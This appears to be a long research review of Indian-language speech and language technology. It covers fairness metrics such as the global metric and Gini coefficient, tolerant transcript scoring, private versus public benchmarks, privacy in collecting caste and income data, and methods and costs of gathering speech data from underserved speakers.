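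Older forms of digital advice have stronger evidence than chatbots do. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts more than 15 randomised trials, across eight countries, of services such as text messages, videos and recorded voice advice. It also cites a meta-analysis in which such tools raised yields overall. Trials like these include people who were offered a service but ignored it. Collis and colleagues say their partners are still preparing rigorous studies of how the chatbots affect yields and incomes.

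### Bhashini and Adi Vaani

Bhashini, which the central government launched in 2022, supplies speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech for other organisations to build into their services, so people usually encounter it inside another organisation's app or helpline. Its translation software was one of the two programs that confused paddy with money. A mistake like that can affect several services at once, and correcting it would help all of them. The number of requests Bhashini handles is a poor measure of how many people it helps, because each question in a phone call can generate several requests.

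The Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, a translation platform for tribal languages, in September 2025. Hindustan Times' *AdiVaani* (2026) describes its aim as getting "hundreds of tribal languages online". IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026), citing a government factsheet, reports that it offered text translation in nine languages by November 2026. These include Bhili and Gondi, which the main tests of speech recognition and language models leave out.

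Adi Vaani had about 35,000 Android downloads and 6,500 monthly users. India had 104.5 million Scheduled Tribe people in 2011, or about 16,000 for each monthly user, though many of them speak a language the platform does not cover or do not need translation. Bhili and Gondi alone have 13.4 million speakers, so even if every monthly user spoke one of the two, the platform would reach only about one speaker in 2,000. Some users are probably officials, teachers or researchers. A nurse who translates a leaflet could help many people who never open the app, so the platform may benefit more people than use it.

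Adi Vaani also offers speech translation, but its developers have collected text much faster than speech. They want 100,000 translated sentence pairs and 100 hours of recordings for each language. By mid-October 2026, state research institutes had contributed 1.39 million sentences in ten languages, an average of 139,000 per language, but only about 300 of the 1,000 hours of speech that ten languages would need. The shortage of recordings matters most for the roughly one in four Scheduled Tribe people aged seven and over who cannot read a translation.

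## Measures that show or hide unequal service

A government department choosing software for a helpline is more likely to compare one overall score per system than to read separate results for 22 languages. The same error rates in Hindi and Maithili can produce an overall score of 95% or 85%, depending on how researchers calculate it.

### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a single score for how well a technology serves speakers of many languages. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, applied it to India's 22 scheduled languages and English. The models they tested are now outdated, but *GlobalBench* (2023) adopted their way of measuring to track progress worldwide.

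The score, called the global metric, combines two quantities for each language:

utility = performance ÷ best possible performance

demand = speakers^τ ÷ (sum of speakers^τ over all languages)

global metric = sum of (demand × utility) over all languages

A model's utility is its performance divided by the best possible performance, which is usually a human's. If people answer 90% of questions correctly and a model answers 70%, the model's utility is 0.78. The analyst chooses τ (tau), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its demand. When τ is 1, a language's demand is its share of all speakers, and when τ is 0, every language counts equally.

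In Voice of India's April results, Sarvam Audio got 5.0% of words wrong in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili. Counting the rest as correct gives accuracies of 95.0% and 75.2%. Khanuja and colleagues count 691.6 million Hindi speakers and 14.3 million Maithili speakers.

| τ | Weight of Hindi | Weight of Maithili | Global metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 92.5% |
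| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 85.1% |

Khanuja and colleagues set τ to 1 to measure the benefit to people rather than to languages. This is reasonable, since a small improvement in Hindi helps more people than a large one in Maithili. But bad service in a smaller language then barely affects the score. A developer could withdraw Maithili altogether and restore the score by raising accuracy in Hindi from 95.0% to 96.6%. Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern worldwide. With τ at 1, the languages where improvement would raise the score most included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good software. Intermediate values favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

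Khanuja and colleagues' speaker numbers include everyone who speaks a language as a first, second or third language, so a Maithili speaker who knows Hindi counts towards both. The totals for the 23 languages add up to about 1.57 billion, while India's population in 2011 was 1.21 billion. Bhojpuri, Bhili and Gondi have no weight of their own, so a system could fail completely in Gondi without lowering its score.

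Accuracy is also a rough measure of usefulness. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two may not be linear. In the earlier example of a parent phoning a health line, when accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, the share of calls in which the nurse missed nothing important fell from 77% to 24%. Word error rates can also exceed 100%, which makes accuracy negative. GPT-4o Mini Transcribe had a rate of 295.9% in Gujarati, which gives an accuracy of minus 196% that an analyst would have to replace with zero.

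The formula also works for groups within a single language. Blasi and colleagues applied it to varieties of Swahili and found that question-answering software was about 10% less useful to coastal speakers in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. An analyst with the right data could do the same for income bands among Hindi speakers.

### The Gini coefficient and missing tests

An average cannot show how unequal the results are, so Khanuja and colleagues added the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every language has the same score and approaches 1 if a single language has all the performance. For n languages with scores y₁ to yₙ, sorted from worst to best:

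G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (n·y₁ + (n−1)·y₂ + … + 1·yₙ) ÷ (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)]

For Maithili at 75.2 and Hindi at 95.0, this gives 0.058.

Khanuja and colleagues reported an average inequality score of about 0.77 for leading models, and compared it with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income inequality. They concluded that performance was very unequal even within one country. However, their tests covered three to ten of the 23 languages, depending on the task, and they gave every untested language a score of zero.

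This choice accounts for nearly all of the result. If k of n languages have equal scores and the rest count as zero, the formula reduces to:

G = 1 − k/n

With three tested languages out of 23, the coefficient is 0.87 even if a model treats those three identically. If the tested languages differ from one another, with a Gini coefficient of g among themselves, the full figure is:

G = 1 − (k/n) × (1 − g)

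The table applies this to MuRIL-large, a Google model for Indian languages, after training on English examples of each task.

| Task | Languages tested | 1 − k/23 | Reported Gini, all 23 | Gini among tested languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 10 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Answering questions | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

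The coefficient therefore depends mostly on how many languages had a test. On the last task, a model that removed every difference between the three tested languages would have lowered it only from 0.88 to 0.87. Khanuja and colleagues found that the coefficient hardly changed from one model to another, even when average performance did. This limit is a simpler explanation than theirs, which was that better models were making the "rich richer". The global metric has the same problem. English, Hindi and Urdu make up 56% of the speaker total, so a model that matched human performance in all three would have scored 56%.

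Counting a missing test as zero has some merit, since nobody can promise good service in a language without checking, and the low score gives researchers a reason to write a test. But if they wrote good tests for the other 20 languages, the coefficient could fall steeply without any user getting better service.

In an appendix, Khanuja and colleagues concede that the 23-language figure does not reflect differences among the tested languages. They report separate figures for those languages, ranging from 0.004 to 0.173. These probably understate inequality, because researchers tend to write tests for mainstream languages first.

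Even with complete data, the coefficient can mislead. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, point out that it depends only on the ratios between scores. If accuracy halved in both Hindi and Maithili, the coefficient would stay at 0.058. A model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect 0. The lowest coefficient in Khanuja and colleagues' appendix, 0.004, is for IndicBERT, the smallest model they tried and the least accurate in English on that task. A model can also have a small coefficient despite large gaps between languages. Of the seven models Uppadhyay and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest coefficient still had a gap between its best and worst languages that averaged about a third of its mean score.

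The result changes again if the analyst measures errors instead of accuracy. Error rates of 5.0% and 24.8% give a coefficient of 0.33, nearly six times the figure for the matching accuracies. Both calculations are correct, so a company could report whichever suits it. The two error rates themselves are more useful to readers.

### Judging a system by its worst language

Another approach is to ignore the average and choose the system that performs best in its weakest language. According to *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of research on Indian languages, Monojit Choudhury and Amit Deshpande proposed this in 2021, following the philosopher John Rawls.

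Ranking systems by their worst language instead of their average can change which one comes first. In the April results that Bhogale and colleagues published for Voice of India, IndicConformer had an average word error rate of 19.0% over the 15 languages, and Gemini 3 Flash had 21.2%. But IndicConformer's worst rate was 35.4%, in Bhojpuri, and Gemini's was 30.8%, in Maithili. A department would therefore choose IndicConformer to minimise the average error rate, but Gemini to limit the error rate in the worst-served language. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) likewise found that better overall performance did not necessarily mean more equal performance across languages.

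This rule also has weaknesses. The worst of many results may come from a small or unusually hard sample. A company can also improve its worst score by dropping the language that received it, and the rule leaves out any language that has no test.

Estimates might partly fill that gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran their seven models on 15 tests covering 63 languages, and fitted a statistical model to the scores. Known features of a language, such as its script, family and the amount of data available, accounted for 79% of the variation between languages in tests of knowledge and 92% in tests of reasoning. An analyst could use such features to guess how a model would do in Gondi, which would be more informative than entering a zero. But the researchers calculated these percentages for languages they had already tested, and predictions for new ones could be much less accurate.

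### Accepting more than one spelling

An unequal score can also come from marking that accepts only the spelling in the reference transcript, especially for words borrowed from English.

Suppose a pensioner says, in code-mixed Hindi, *mera passbook statement download nahin hua* ("my passbook statement did not download"), and the software writes *mera pass book statement daunlod nahin hua*. Any reader would understand the transcript, but standard scoring counts a substitution and an insertion for *pass book* and another substitution for *daunlod*, which makes three errors in six words, or 50%. A real transcript would probably be in Devanagari, where the English words can vary in the same way.

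Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, replaced the single transcript with a list of accepted forms at each position:

*mera* [*passbook*, *pass book*] *statement* [*download*, *daunlod*] *nahin hua*

The scoring program compares the software's output with every combination the list allows and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The pensioner's sentence now has no errors. If the software had also dropped *nahin* ("not"), standard scoring would count four errors, while the tolerant version would count only that omission, which reverses the meaning.

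To build the lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested variants for each word in the context of its sentence, and 61 native speakers added missing forms and removed wrong ones. This took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as typing a new transcript. The table shows the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on Canary, a model the team had trained further on Indian speech.

| Word error rate | Canary, one spelling | Canary, several spellings | Gemini, one spelling | Gemini, several spellings |
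|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.2% | 8.9% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Gujarati | 14.6% | 9.7% | 18.6% | 12.3% |
| Tamil | 27.0% | 17.2% | 44.4% | 21.5% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% | 16.0% | 37.0% | 20.8% |

Strict scoring, which accepts only one spelling, exaggerated the differences between languages and between systems. Canary's error rate was 16.9 percentage points higher in Malayalam than in Hindi under strict scoring, but only 7.1 points higher under tolerant scoring, which accepts several spellings. In Tamil, Gemini trailed Canary by 17.4 points under strict scoring and by 4.3 under tolerant scoring, probably because Canary had learned more of the spellings common in Indian transcripts.

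The tolerant scores are also closer to human judgment. The researchers asked experienced transcribers to correct only the errors in Canary's output, and counted the changes. Tolerant scores were still 6.9 points higher than this count on average, which the researchers attribute to unclear recordings. Some of the difference may also arise because people correcting a draft let doubtful words stand.

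Whoever writes the list of accepted forms can influence the results. Bhogale and Javed's team found that Gemini's unedited lists gave scores close to those from the human-edited ones, and concluded that the lists could substitute for human work. The team includes a researcher from Sarvam AI, one of the companies it tested. But in the later *Vimarsha* test, Bhogale and colleagues warned that language models may invent spellings. They took candidate forms from the output of several speech recognisers and had 133 annotators check them.

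Voice of India relied more on software. Gemini 3 Flash proposed the variants and then removed those it judged invalid, although it was also one of the 14 systems being tested. When at least four of the eight best systems agreed on wording that was not on the list and differed enough in meaning, an annotator checked the recording and could add the wording if the sound was ambiguous. This is sensible for a noisy call, but if four systems trained mostly on standard Hindi misheard a rural word in the same way, an annotator who did not know the word might accept their version, and the error would not count in the score.

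### Closed and public tests

A developer who can download a test can train a system to do well on it without making the system more useful. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), at the voice technology company Hume AI, show how this happens in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. They examined 11 open speech recognisers, mainly on a public set of English speeches from the European Parliament. Its transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, a speaker may say "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President", so a system that correctly transcribes the full phrase loses marks.

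The highest-scoring models often reproduced mistakes in the test transcripts. Some also filled in the right number where the researchers had silenced it in the recording, and switched between "Mr" and "Mister" to match each test's spelling. The behaviour often weakened on parliamentary speeches from June 2026, which none of the models could have trained on. Part of their high scores therefore came from learning the test and its speakers. Lebryk and colleagues did not examine Indian tests, but the same thing could happen with any public test.

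The evidence of overfitting to public tests is weaker for Indian languages than for Turkish. Bhogale and colleagues warn of overfitting to FLEURS, the public test of read sentences, but systems would do worse on Voice of India's phone conversations even without overfitting. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a clearer case in Turkish. A model trained on 997 hours of speech scored best on every test set that its training data covered, but not on a private set of noisy recordings.

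Closed tests make this kind of tuning harder, but outsiders cannot check them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that they give too much authority to whoever runs them, and *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that people without access find it harder to interpret a change in scores. This has already happened with Voice of India, where IndicConformer's score improved between April and August without explanation. If the test had been public, anyone could have rerun the model and found out why.

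Closed tests are not completely private either, because an evaluator has to send a commercial model the questions or recordings to test it, and the company may keep them. Truong, Wang and colleagues point this out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* and recommend keeping the test material private while publishing the test's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. One of their examples is the American standards institute NIST, which tests companies' face recognition software on images that the companies never see, and publishes the results.

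Keeping test recordings secret can also conflict with reporting scores by group. In *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), Hugging Face announced private recordings for a widely used ranking of English speech recognisers, including about two and a half hours of Indian English. To stop developers from targeting one accent, the ranking gives no separate score for each set. It combines the Indian recordings with other non-American ones, so users cannot tell from it which system recognises Indian English best. Hugging Face also leaves the private sets out of its default average, partly because the two firms that supplied them sell similar data to developers.

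For Indian speech, the best compromise is probably a private test set with a public sample, run by a body that has no recogniser of its own. Voice of India already has a public sample and tests systems on its private set on request, while *Vimarsha* is entirely public. The body could publish its sampling plan, scoring program and results by group without releasing the main recordings. It could also run one unchanged open model in every round, since a change in that model's score would show that the test had changed.

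### What a report needs to reveal class gaps

A developer or government department could publish most of the following without revealing any test recordings.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Language variety, in the speaker's own words | Haryanvi and Bhojpuri speakers can disappear into an average for Hindi |
| District, and whether the speaker has migrated | Migrants may get much worse service than other speakers of their language |
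| Schooling and income, within each language | An overall gap may only reflect which languages each group speaks |
| Type of phone, and how many recordings were discarded | Removing noisy calls can remove a class gap |
| Number of speakers and margin of error for each group | Small groups can differ by chance |
| The worst-served group | Its members may be too few to affect the average |
| Unsupported languages, with their numbers of speakers | An average over supported languages leaves them out |

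Anyone who publishes a language model test also needs to report how many of its translated questions native speakers have checked, since faulty questions can create a gap in scores between languages.

The sample size determines how small a gap the report can detect. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ speakers, the margin of error on the difference between their average error rates is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

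Suppose s, the typical spread of error rates among individual speakers, is 15 percentage points, an illustrative figure. Detecting a 2-point gap would then take about 430 speakers in each group. Voice of India found gaps of at most 2 points between income groups for its two leading systems. It has 390 Bhojpuri speakers. Split into three equal income bands, they would give a margin of error of 3.6 points, so a real 2-point gap could easily go unnoticed. An average for a single district with four speakers could be wrong by about 15 points either way.

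Testing every combination of traits would take too many speakers. Dividing speakers of the 22 scheduled languages by three income bands, by sex and by rural or urban home makes 264 groups. At 430 speakers each, the test would need over 110,000 people, about three times as many as in Voice of India. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book on law and policy with a focus on India, recommend testing the groups that seem most at risk, based on local knowledge. For a farm helpline in Bihar, the test might compare unschooled women who speak Maithili and Bhojpuri with men who finished school.

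Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a minimum standard of performance in every language a system offers, with the remaining gap made public. Companies could then not use a good average to excuse bad service in one language. On its own, the standard would encourage companies to withdraw their weakest languages, so they would also have to publish a list of the languages they don't support. The list should include what happens to a caller who speaks one of them, such as whether the caller is passed to a person or transcribed as if speaking Hindi.

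### Recording caste and income

Reporting results by class requires asking people about their income or schooling, and reporting them by caste requires collecting information that others could use against the people who provide it. A lender that recorded borrowers' castes for an audit could also use them to set interest rates. A leak could expose people to harassment.

Darapaneni and colleagues write that no performance data by caste exist for any system in use in India. This is slightly too strong, because Rai and colleagues report such data for lecture captions. The broader point holds, since nobody has published any for a helpline or a lending app.

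To avoid recording anyone's caste, Darapaneni and colleagues suggest sending a system invented applications that differ only in surname, or comparing results between postcodes. Changing surnames could work well for testing a lending model or a chatbot, but it would not help with speech recognition, because the voice stays the same. Comparing postcodes avoids personal questions, but it can give the wrong answer about individuals, as the comparison of error rates in Kerala and Uttar Pradesh showed. The European Union's AI Act instead lets developers process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

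For speech technology, it is safer to ask paid volunteers in a test about caste and class than to ask people who are using the service. A helpline caller who needs advice about a sick child may feel unable to refuse a question about caste, or may hang up. Volunteers can refuse, and researchers can store their answers separately from their names and phone numbers. Income bands, schooling and a few questions about household possessions would be enough for most comparisons of class. Phone type is even less sensitive, and an app can often detect it without asking.

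Even volunteers face some risk, because people can be recognised by their voices. If a public test labelled each recording with district, occupation and caste, a neighbour might recognise the speaker and learn those details. This is another reason to keep the detailed recordings private and publish only averages for groups above a minimum size. The minimum would hide results for some of the smallest and possibly worst-served groups, such as Gondi speakers without schooling in a single district. Combining several districts would protect these speakers and still allow a published result, but it could hide a problem confined to one district.

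## Trials of ways to collect data

If a speech recogniser fails Maithili speakers who never went to school, developers usually need recordings of such speakers to improve it. The most common way to collect recordings is to have people read aloud, which excludes anyone who cannot read. *VAANI* lists 20 earlier collections of Indian speech, 12 of which consist entirely of people reading aloud.

### Reading a sentence or describing a picture

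Recording people as they read aloud saves money because the sentence on the screen also serves as the transcript. *RESPIN-S1.0* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used this method in nine languages, including Bhojpuri, Magahi and Chhattisgarhi, and covers over 38 dialects. Native speakers of the dialects wrote the sentences, which are about farming and finance. The dataset should contain many words that news sentences would lack.

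Read speech may be less useful for training a recogniser to transcribe people talking without a script. SraVaani, the recogniser for 65 languages, was trained on 1,247 hours of transcribed Bhojpuri, but only 25 of those hours come from people describing pictures. Most of the rest is probably RESPIN's read speech. SraVaani still got about a third of words wrong when Bhojpuri speakers described pictures.

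Those descriptions come from Vaani, a project of the Indian Institute of Science and Google. Participants look at a photograph and say whatever comes to mind for 10 to 20 seconds, in the language they use at home. Many of the photographs come from the speaker's district. The method works for people who cannot read, and for languages without a settled script, such as Paniya and Wancho.

Three companies hired coordinators in each district to find speakers. They aimed for at least 800 people per district, half of them women, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 70. Speakers had to prove with identity documents that they were local, and nobody could contribute more than 15 minutes. By early 2026 the project had recorded 158,441 people and transcribed 6.5% of their speech.

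Women made up 53% of the speakers, but the other targets were harder to meet. About 61% of speakers were in their twenties, and at most 13% had left school before finishing tenth grade. About 19% of Indians aged seven and over cannot read, so this group would be under-represented even if none of that 13% could read. Removing the need to read is not enough by itself to recruit people who can't. Speakers also had to record somewhere quiet, without kitchen noise or crying children, which is difficult in a crowded home.

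Vaani covers 105 languages, but 57 of them have less than ten hours of audio. The project has transcribed 17 minutes of its 9.6 hours of Gondi and 10 minutes of its 3.1 hours of Bhili. Hindi accounts for 48% of the audio, although only about 27% of Indians gave "Hindi" as their mother tongue in 2011. The choice of districts may explain some of this difference, but some people probably spoke Hindi to the coordinator instead of their home language.

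*IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) addressed recruitment more directly, with quotas requiring at least 15% of speakers to have had no schooling and at least 10% to do manual work. Participants who could speak a language but not read it got no reading tasks. Most people answered questions about their lives and interests, and pairs acted out scenes, such as a customer bargaining over vegetables. The team recorded on farms and in homes, mostly on participants' own phones. The pairs talked over ordinary phone lines because many poorer people have no smartphone. These recordings resemble helpline calls more closely than Vaani's quiet recordings do.

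IndicVoices covers only the 22 scheduled languages, yet by 2024 it had employed 1,893 people to collect 7,348 hours of speech. Commercial agencies could find speakers of Hindi or Tamil but often had no contacts in the remote areas where people speak Dogri, Manipuri or Santali. For 12 of the languages, the team turned instead to language foundations, universities and independent social workers.

Vaani's team trained three existing speech recognisers further on its recordings in six languages and reports large improvements. In Bhojpuri and Chakma, however, the team could test the recognisers only on other Vaani recordings. It also did not compare training on picture descriptions with training on the same amount of read speech, so the strongest argument for using pictures is still that more people can take part.

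### Learning from the pictures

Vaani's pictures can also help train a speech network without transcripts. SraVaani's developers first trained their network to fill in hidden stretches of audio, then trained it on 11.85 million pairs of recordings and photographs.

In this stage, an existing image program turns each photograph into lists of numbers that reflect what it shows. The speech network produces similar lists for each recording. The training program measures how alike the two are, which gives a similarity score s, and converts it into an estimated chance that the recording and photograph belong together:

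chance of a match = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(t × s + b))

The program learns the numbers t and b along with the network. It adjusts the network to raise this chance for true pairs and lower it for all other pairings in the batch. If one person describes a tractor in Garo and another describes a temple, the network gradually learns to tell the two recordings apart by their meaning, without transcripts. Developers then discard the matching part and train the rest on transcripts.

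Pulikodan and colleagues credit this stage with helping low-resource languages, but their report on SraVaani does not compare the model with one that skipped it. Three of them, Pulikodan, Desai and Ghosh (2026), made that comparison in a separate experiment on a similar network, reported in *Audio-Image Alignment as a Continued-Pretraining Stage in Automatic Speech Recognition*. They prepared the network in four ways, trained each version on the same 94 hours of transcribed speech in 11 large languages, and tested it on read sentences from FLEURS.

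| Preparation before the transcripts | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 66.0% |
| Audio only, with extra training | 66.4% |
| Audio, then matching pictures | 49.8% |
| Audio, then randomly shuffled pictures | 72.6% |

The second and fourth rows show that extra training without pictures did not help and that wrong pictures made results worse, so the gain must come from the link between what people said and what they saw. Error rates fell in every language, least in Bengali (8 percentage points) and most in Kannada (36).

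In the separate experiment, with 100 hours of transcripts in a single language, pictures cut Vaani error rates by 5 to 7 points in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu. The gain in SraVaani is probably smaller, at least in Hindi, because SraVaani learned from over 300 times as much transcribed speech and the benefit in the experiment shrank as transcripts increased. Languages with less than an hour of transcripts could benefit more, but the experiment included none of them. An error rate of 49.8% is far too high for a helpline.

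### Recordings from the same district

Recording in every district is expensive, so it matters how much training on local speech helps. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *A study on the impact of region specific data on the performance*, chose 25 districts and five languages from Vaani. For each district, they trained separate copies of two existing recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper-small and Meta's Wav2vec2, on that district's speech, which made 50 models. They tested each model on speech from its own district and from the other districts for the same language.

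| Word error rate | Whisper, no extra training | Whisper, another district's speech | Whisper, same district's speech | Wav2vec2, another district's speech | Wav2vec2, same district's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 162% | 75% | 65% | 71% | 65% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 145% | 61% | 54% | 57% | 52% |
| Hindi | 134% | 39% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Kannada | 166% | 94% | 90% | 65% | 62% |
| Bengali | 307% | 51% | 50% | 39% | 36% |

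Training on speech from the same district gave error rates 1 to 10 points lower than training on speech from another district. But most of the improvement came from having any suitable speech in the language. In Hindi, training on another district's recordings cut Whisper's error rate from 134% to 39%, and local recordings cut it only 5 points further. The largest local advantage, in Maithili, is quite uncertain because it comes from four districts with about nine hours of training speech between them.

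The study does not show whether more data from elsewhere would help as much as local data, because each model was trained on speech from a single district. The Maithili data included half an hour from Bhagalpur and 5.3 hours from Samastipur. A funder would want to know whether people in Bhagalpur would gain more from another hour of their own speech or from 20 more hours of Samastipur's. To find out, researchers would have to train models on several districts together and vary the amount from each.

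Models trained on speech from one district tended to make more errors on speech from districts further away, but the link was weak. The correlation between distance and error rate averaged 0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for Wav2vec2. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly 4% to 9% of the variation in error rates. Distance is therefore a poor guide to where new recordings would help most.

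### Dividing a budget between languages

A developer who can afford only a fixed number of labelled examples must choose which languages to collect them in. Khanuja and colleagues studied this choice in 2022 with software that finds names of people and places in text. They had labelled examples in seven languages and tested the software in ten.

The researchers first measured how examples in each of the seven languages affected the score in each of the ten, and used the results to estimate what one more example would add. A program then allocated the budget one example at a time, always choosing the language with the largest estimated combined improvement in the global metric and the Gini coefficient. The table shows the global metric, out of 100, for Google's MuRIL-large.

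| Languages of the examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 60.4 | 65.4 | 70.5 |
| Hindi only | 71.3 | 74.8 | Not available |
| Even split | 74.1 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Optimised split | 73.6 | 78.3 | 79.9 |

With the optimised split, 1,000 examples scored 73.6, compared with 70.5 for 10,000 examples in English. An even split of 1,000 scored slightly higher than the optimised one. Khanuja and colleagues write that their method gave a higher score in five of six cases across two models, but their figures show that it beat the even split in three, tied in one and lost in two. The optimised split was close to even, so a developer could skip the preliminary measurements and use an even split with almost no loss in score.

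Much of the gain came from not using English. Examples in Hindi alone scored 71.3, and with the other model they slightly beat both splits at the smallest budget. The scoring favours Hindi, which has about half the weight among the ten languages tested, but with both models, spreading 5,000 examples across languages still beat using only Hindi. The models are old and the task is narrow, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to a current chatbot.

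### Translating English text

Developers can produce training text for language models without asking anyone to speak or write. In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released a corpus of English documents that software had translated into the 22 scheduled languages. It contains 2.83 trillion tokens, 88% of them in twelve large languages. About two-fifths of the English documents were questions and answers that software had generated from web pages. The rest included mathematics, code and general web text.

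For the twelve large languages, Google's Gemma 4 31B translated each document and then scored its own translation out of 100. The pipeline kept translations that scored at least 75. It sent the others back to Gemma with a list of faults and dropped any that still scored below 75 after rewriting. Gemma may score its own translations too high. When the team planted errors, Gemma was worst at detecting missing information and leftover English.

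Token counts make some parts of the corpus look larger than they are. Odia has 320 billion tokens and Hindi has 149 billion, although the Odia text comes from slightly less English text than the Hindi does.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports what the translations added in the twelve large languages. The team continued training an NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. One version used existing public text, which included some older machine translations. Another combined ordinary Indian web text with the new corpus.

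| Average score | Before training | Existing public text | Web text and new translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam questions | 44.4 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| Advanced academic questions | 29.3 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| School science | 53.7 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| School arithmetic | 40.4 | 67.7 | 75.7 |

Most of the improvement came from text that was already public. The new translations added 8.0 points in arithmetic but only 1.3 on Indian exam questions. Models may learn general skills from translated English text better than they learn facts about India, which would explain the difference. The last three tests are translations from English, so they may also favour a model trained on translated text. The team ran each version only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

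A language may need much less translated text than the corpus provides. In Punjabi, a pool of 10 billion translated tokens raised the arithmetic score from 66.7 to 78.2, and tripling the pool raised it only to 79.8. The ten smaller scheduled languages have 19 to 50 billion tokens each, which could be enough if the translations are good. But the experiments did not include these languages, and the team has not established how well the software's quality scores for them match native speakers' judgments.

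The corpus also includes text in Latin letters for the twelve large languages, and here the benefit was much larger. The experimental model solved only 30% of arithmetic problems in Latin-letter Malayalam, while a version trained on such text solved 73%. The two versions also differed in other ways, but a gain this large strongly suggests that developers should include the spelling people use on their phones in training data.

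Training on Indian text modestly lowered some English scores. In a separate set of runs, six of twelve English measures fell whether Indian languages made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training text. None fell by more than 2.6 points, and several of the other measures rose.

The translated corpus still carries the subjects and assumptions of its English sources, as a translated test does, and the team acknowledges that translation cannot guarantee representative cultural coverage. The corpus also leaves out Bhojpuri, Gondi and every other unscheduled language. Translating into Gondi at scale would first require a good machine translation system, and developers would need Gondi sentences from people to build it, such as those that communities have contributed to Adi Vaani.

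### Paying people for their speech

Khanuja and colleagues recommend paying rural, low-income workers to supply data. They cite *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, by Basil Abraham and colleagues (2020), as evidence that such work provides extra income without lowering data quality.

Larger projects have since used the same approach, often through Karya, a name shared by an app and an organisation. The app, an open-source Android program from Microsoft, gives people small paid tasks and works without a constant internet connection. IndicVoices adapted it for its recordings. The organisation was one of the three companies that collected speech for Vaani.

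Speakers contributed an average of 12 minutes of speech each to Vaani and 27 minutes each to the first release of IndicVoices. Short recordings from many people give a recogniser a wider range of voices to train on, but they also mean that each person gets a single small payment and not a regular income. Transcription offers longer work, and Vaani required its transcribers to come from the same district as the speakers, but this work goes to people who can read and write.

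*VAANI* publishes the rules for paying the companies but not how much its speakers earned. If more than 10% of a batch of recordings broke the specifications, the project rejected the whole batch. It also rejected all of a speaker's recordings if fewer than 40 of their picture descriptions passed. These rules protect quality, but they could leave speakers unpaid for rejected work unless the companies absorbed the loss.

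Both projects obtained signed consent. In IndicVoices, a local recruiter told people what the data was for and what they would earn, and a coordinator explained this again before asking them to sign. People who cannot read have to trust that the form matches the explanation.

Consent is also hard to withdraw once recordings are public, because speakers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Vaani's licence lets anyone copy and reuse its data, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. Under that licence, a company that builds a product from the recordings owes the speakers nothing. The public files leave out names but include each speaker's postcode, gender, languages and places of residence. The project acknowledges that people could misuse recordings to clone voices.

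### Cost, coverage and measured gain

The projects publish too little about spending to compare prices, but they differ clearly in what they have to pay for.

| Method | Main cost | Coverage | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud (RESPIN) | Writing sentences and recording readers | 9 languages, over 38 dialects | No separate figure |
| Quotas by schooling and work (IndicVoices) | Large field teams and transcription | 22 scheduled languages | No separate figure |
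| Describing pictures (Vaani) | Field teams, photographs and some transcription | 105 languages, 57 with under ten hours | Fewer errors in six languages |
| Training on those pictures | Computing | Tested in 11 large Indian languages | Error rate down from 66% to 50% with few transcripts |
| Recording in the same district | Field teams and transcription in each district | Tested in 25 districts, 5 languages | 1 to 10 points fewer errors than with another district's speech |
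| Splitting labels between languages | Annotators in several languages | Tested in 10 languages | 74.1 against 60.4 for English only, with 1,000 examples |
| Translating English text | Computing | 22 scheduled languages, gains tested in 12 | 1.3 points on Indian exams, 8.0 in arithmetic |

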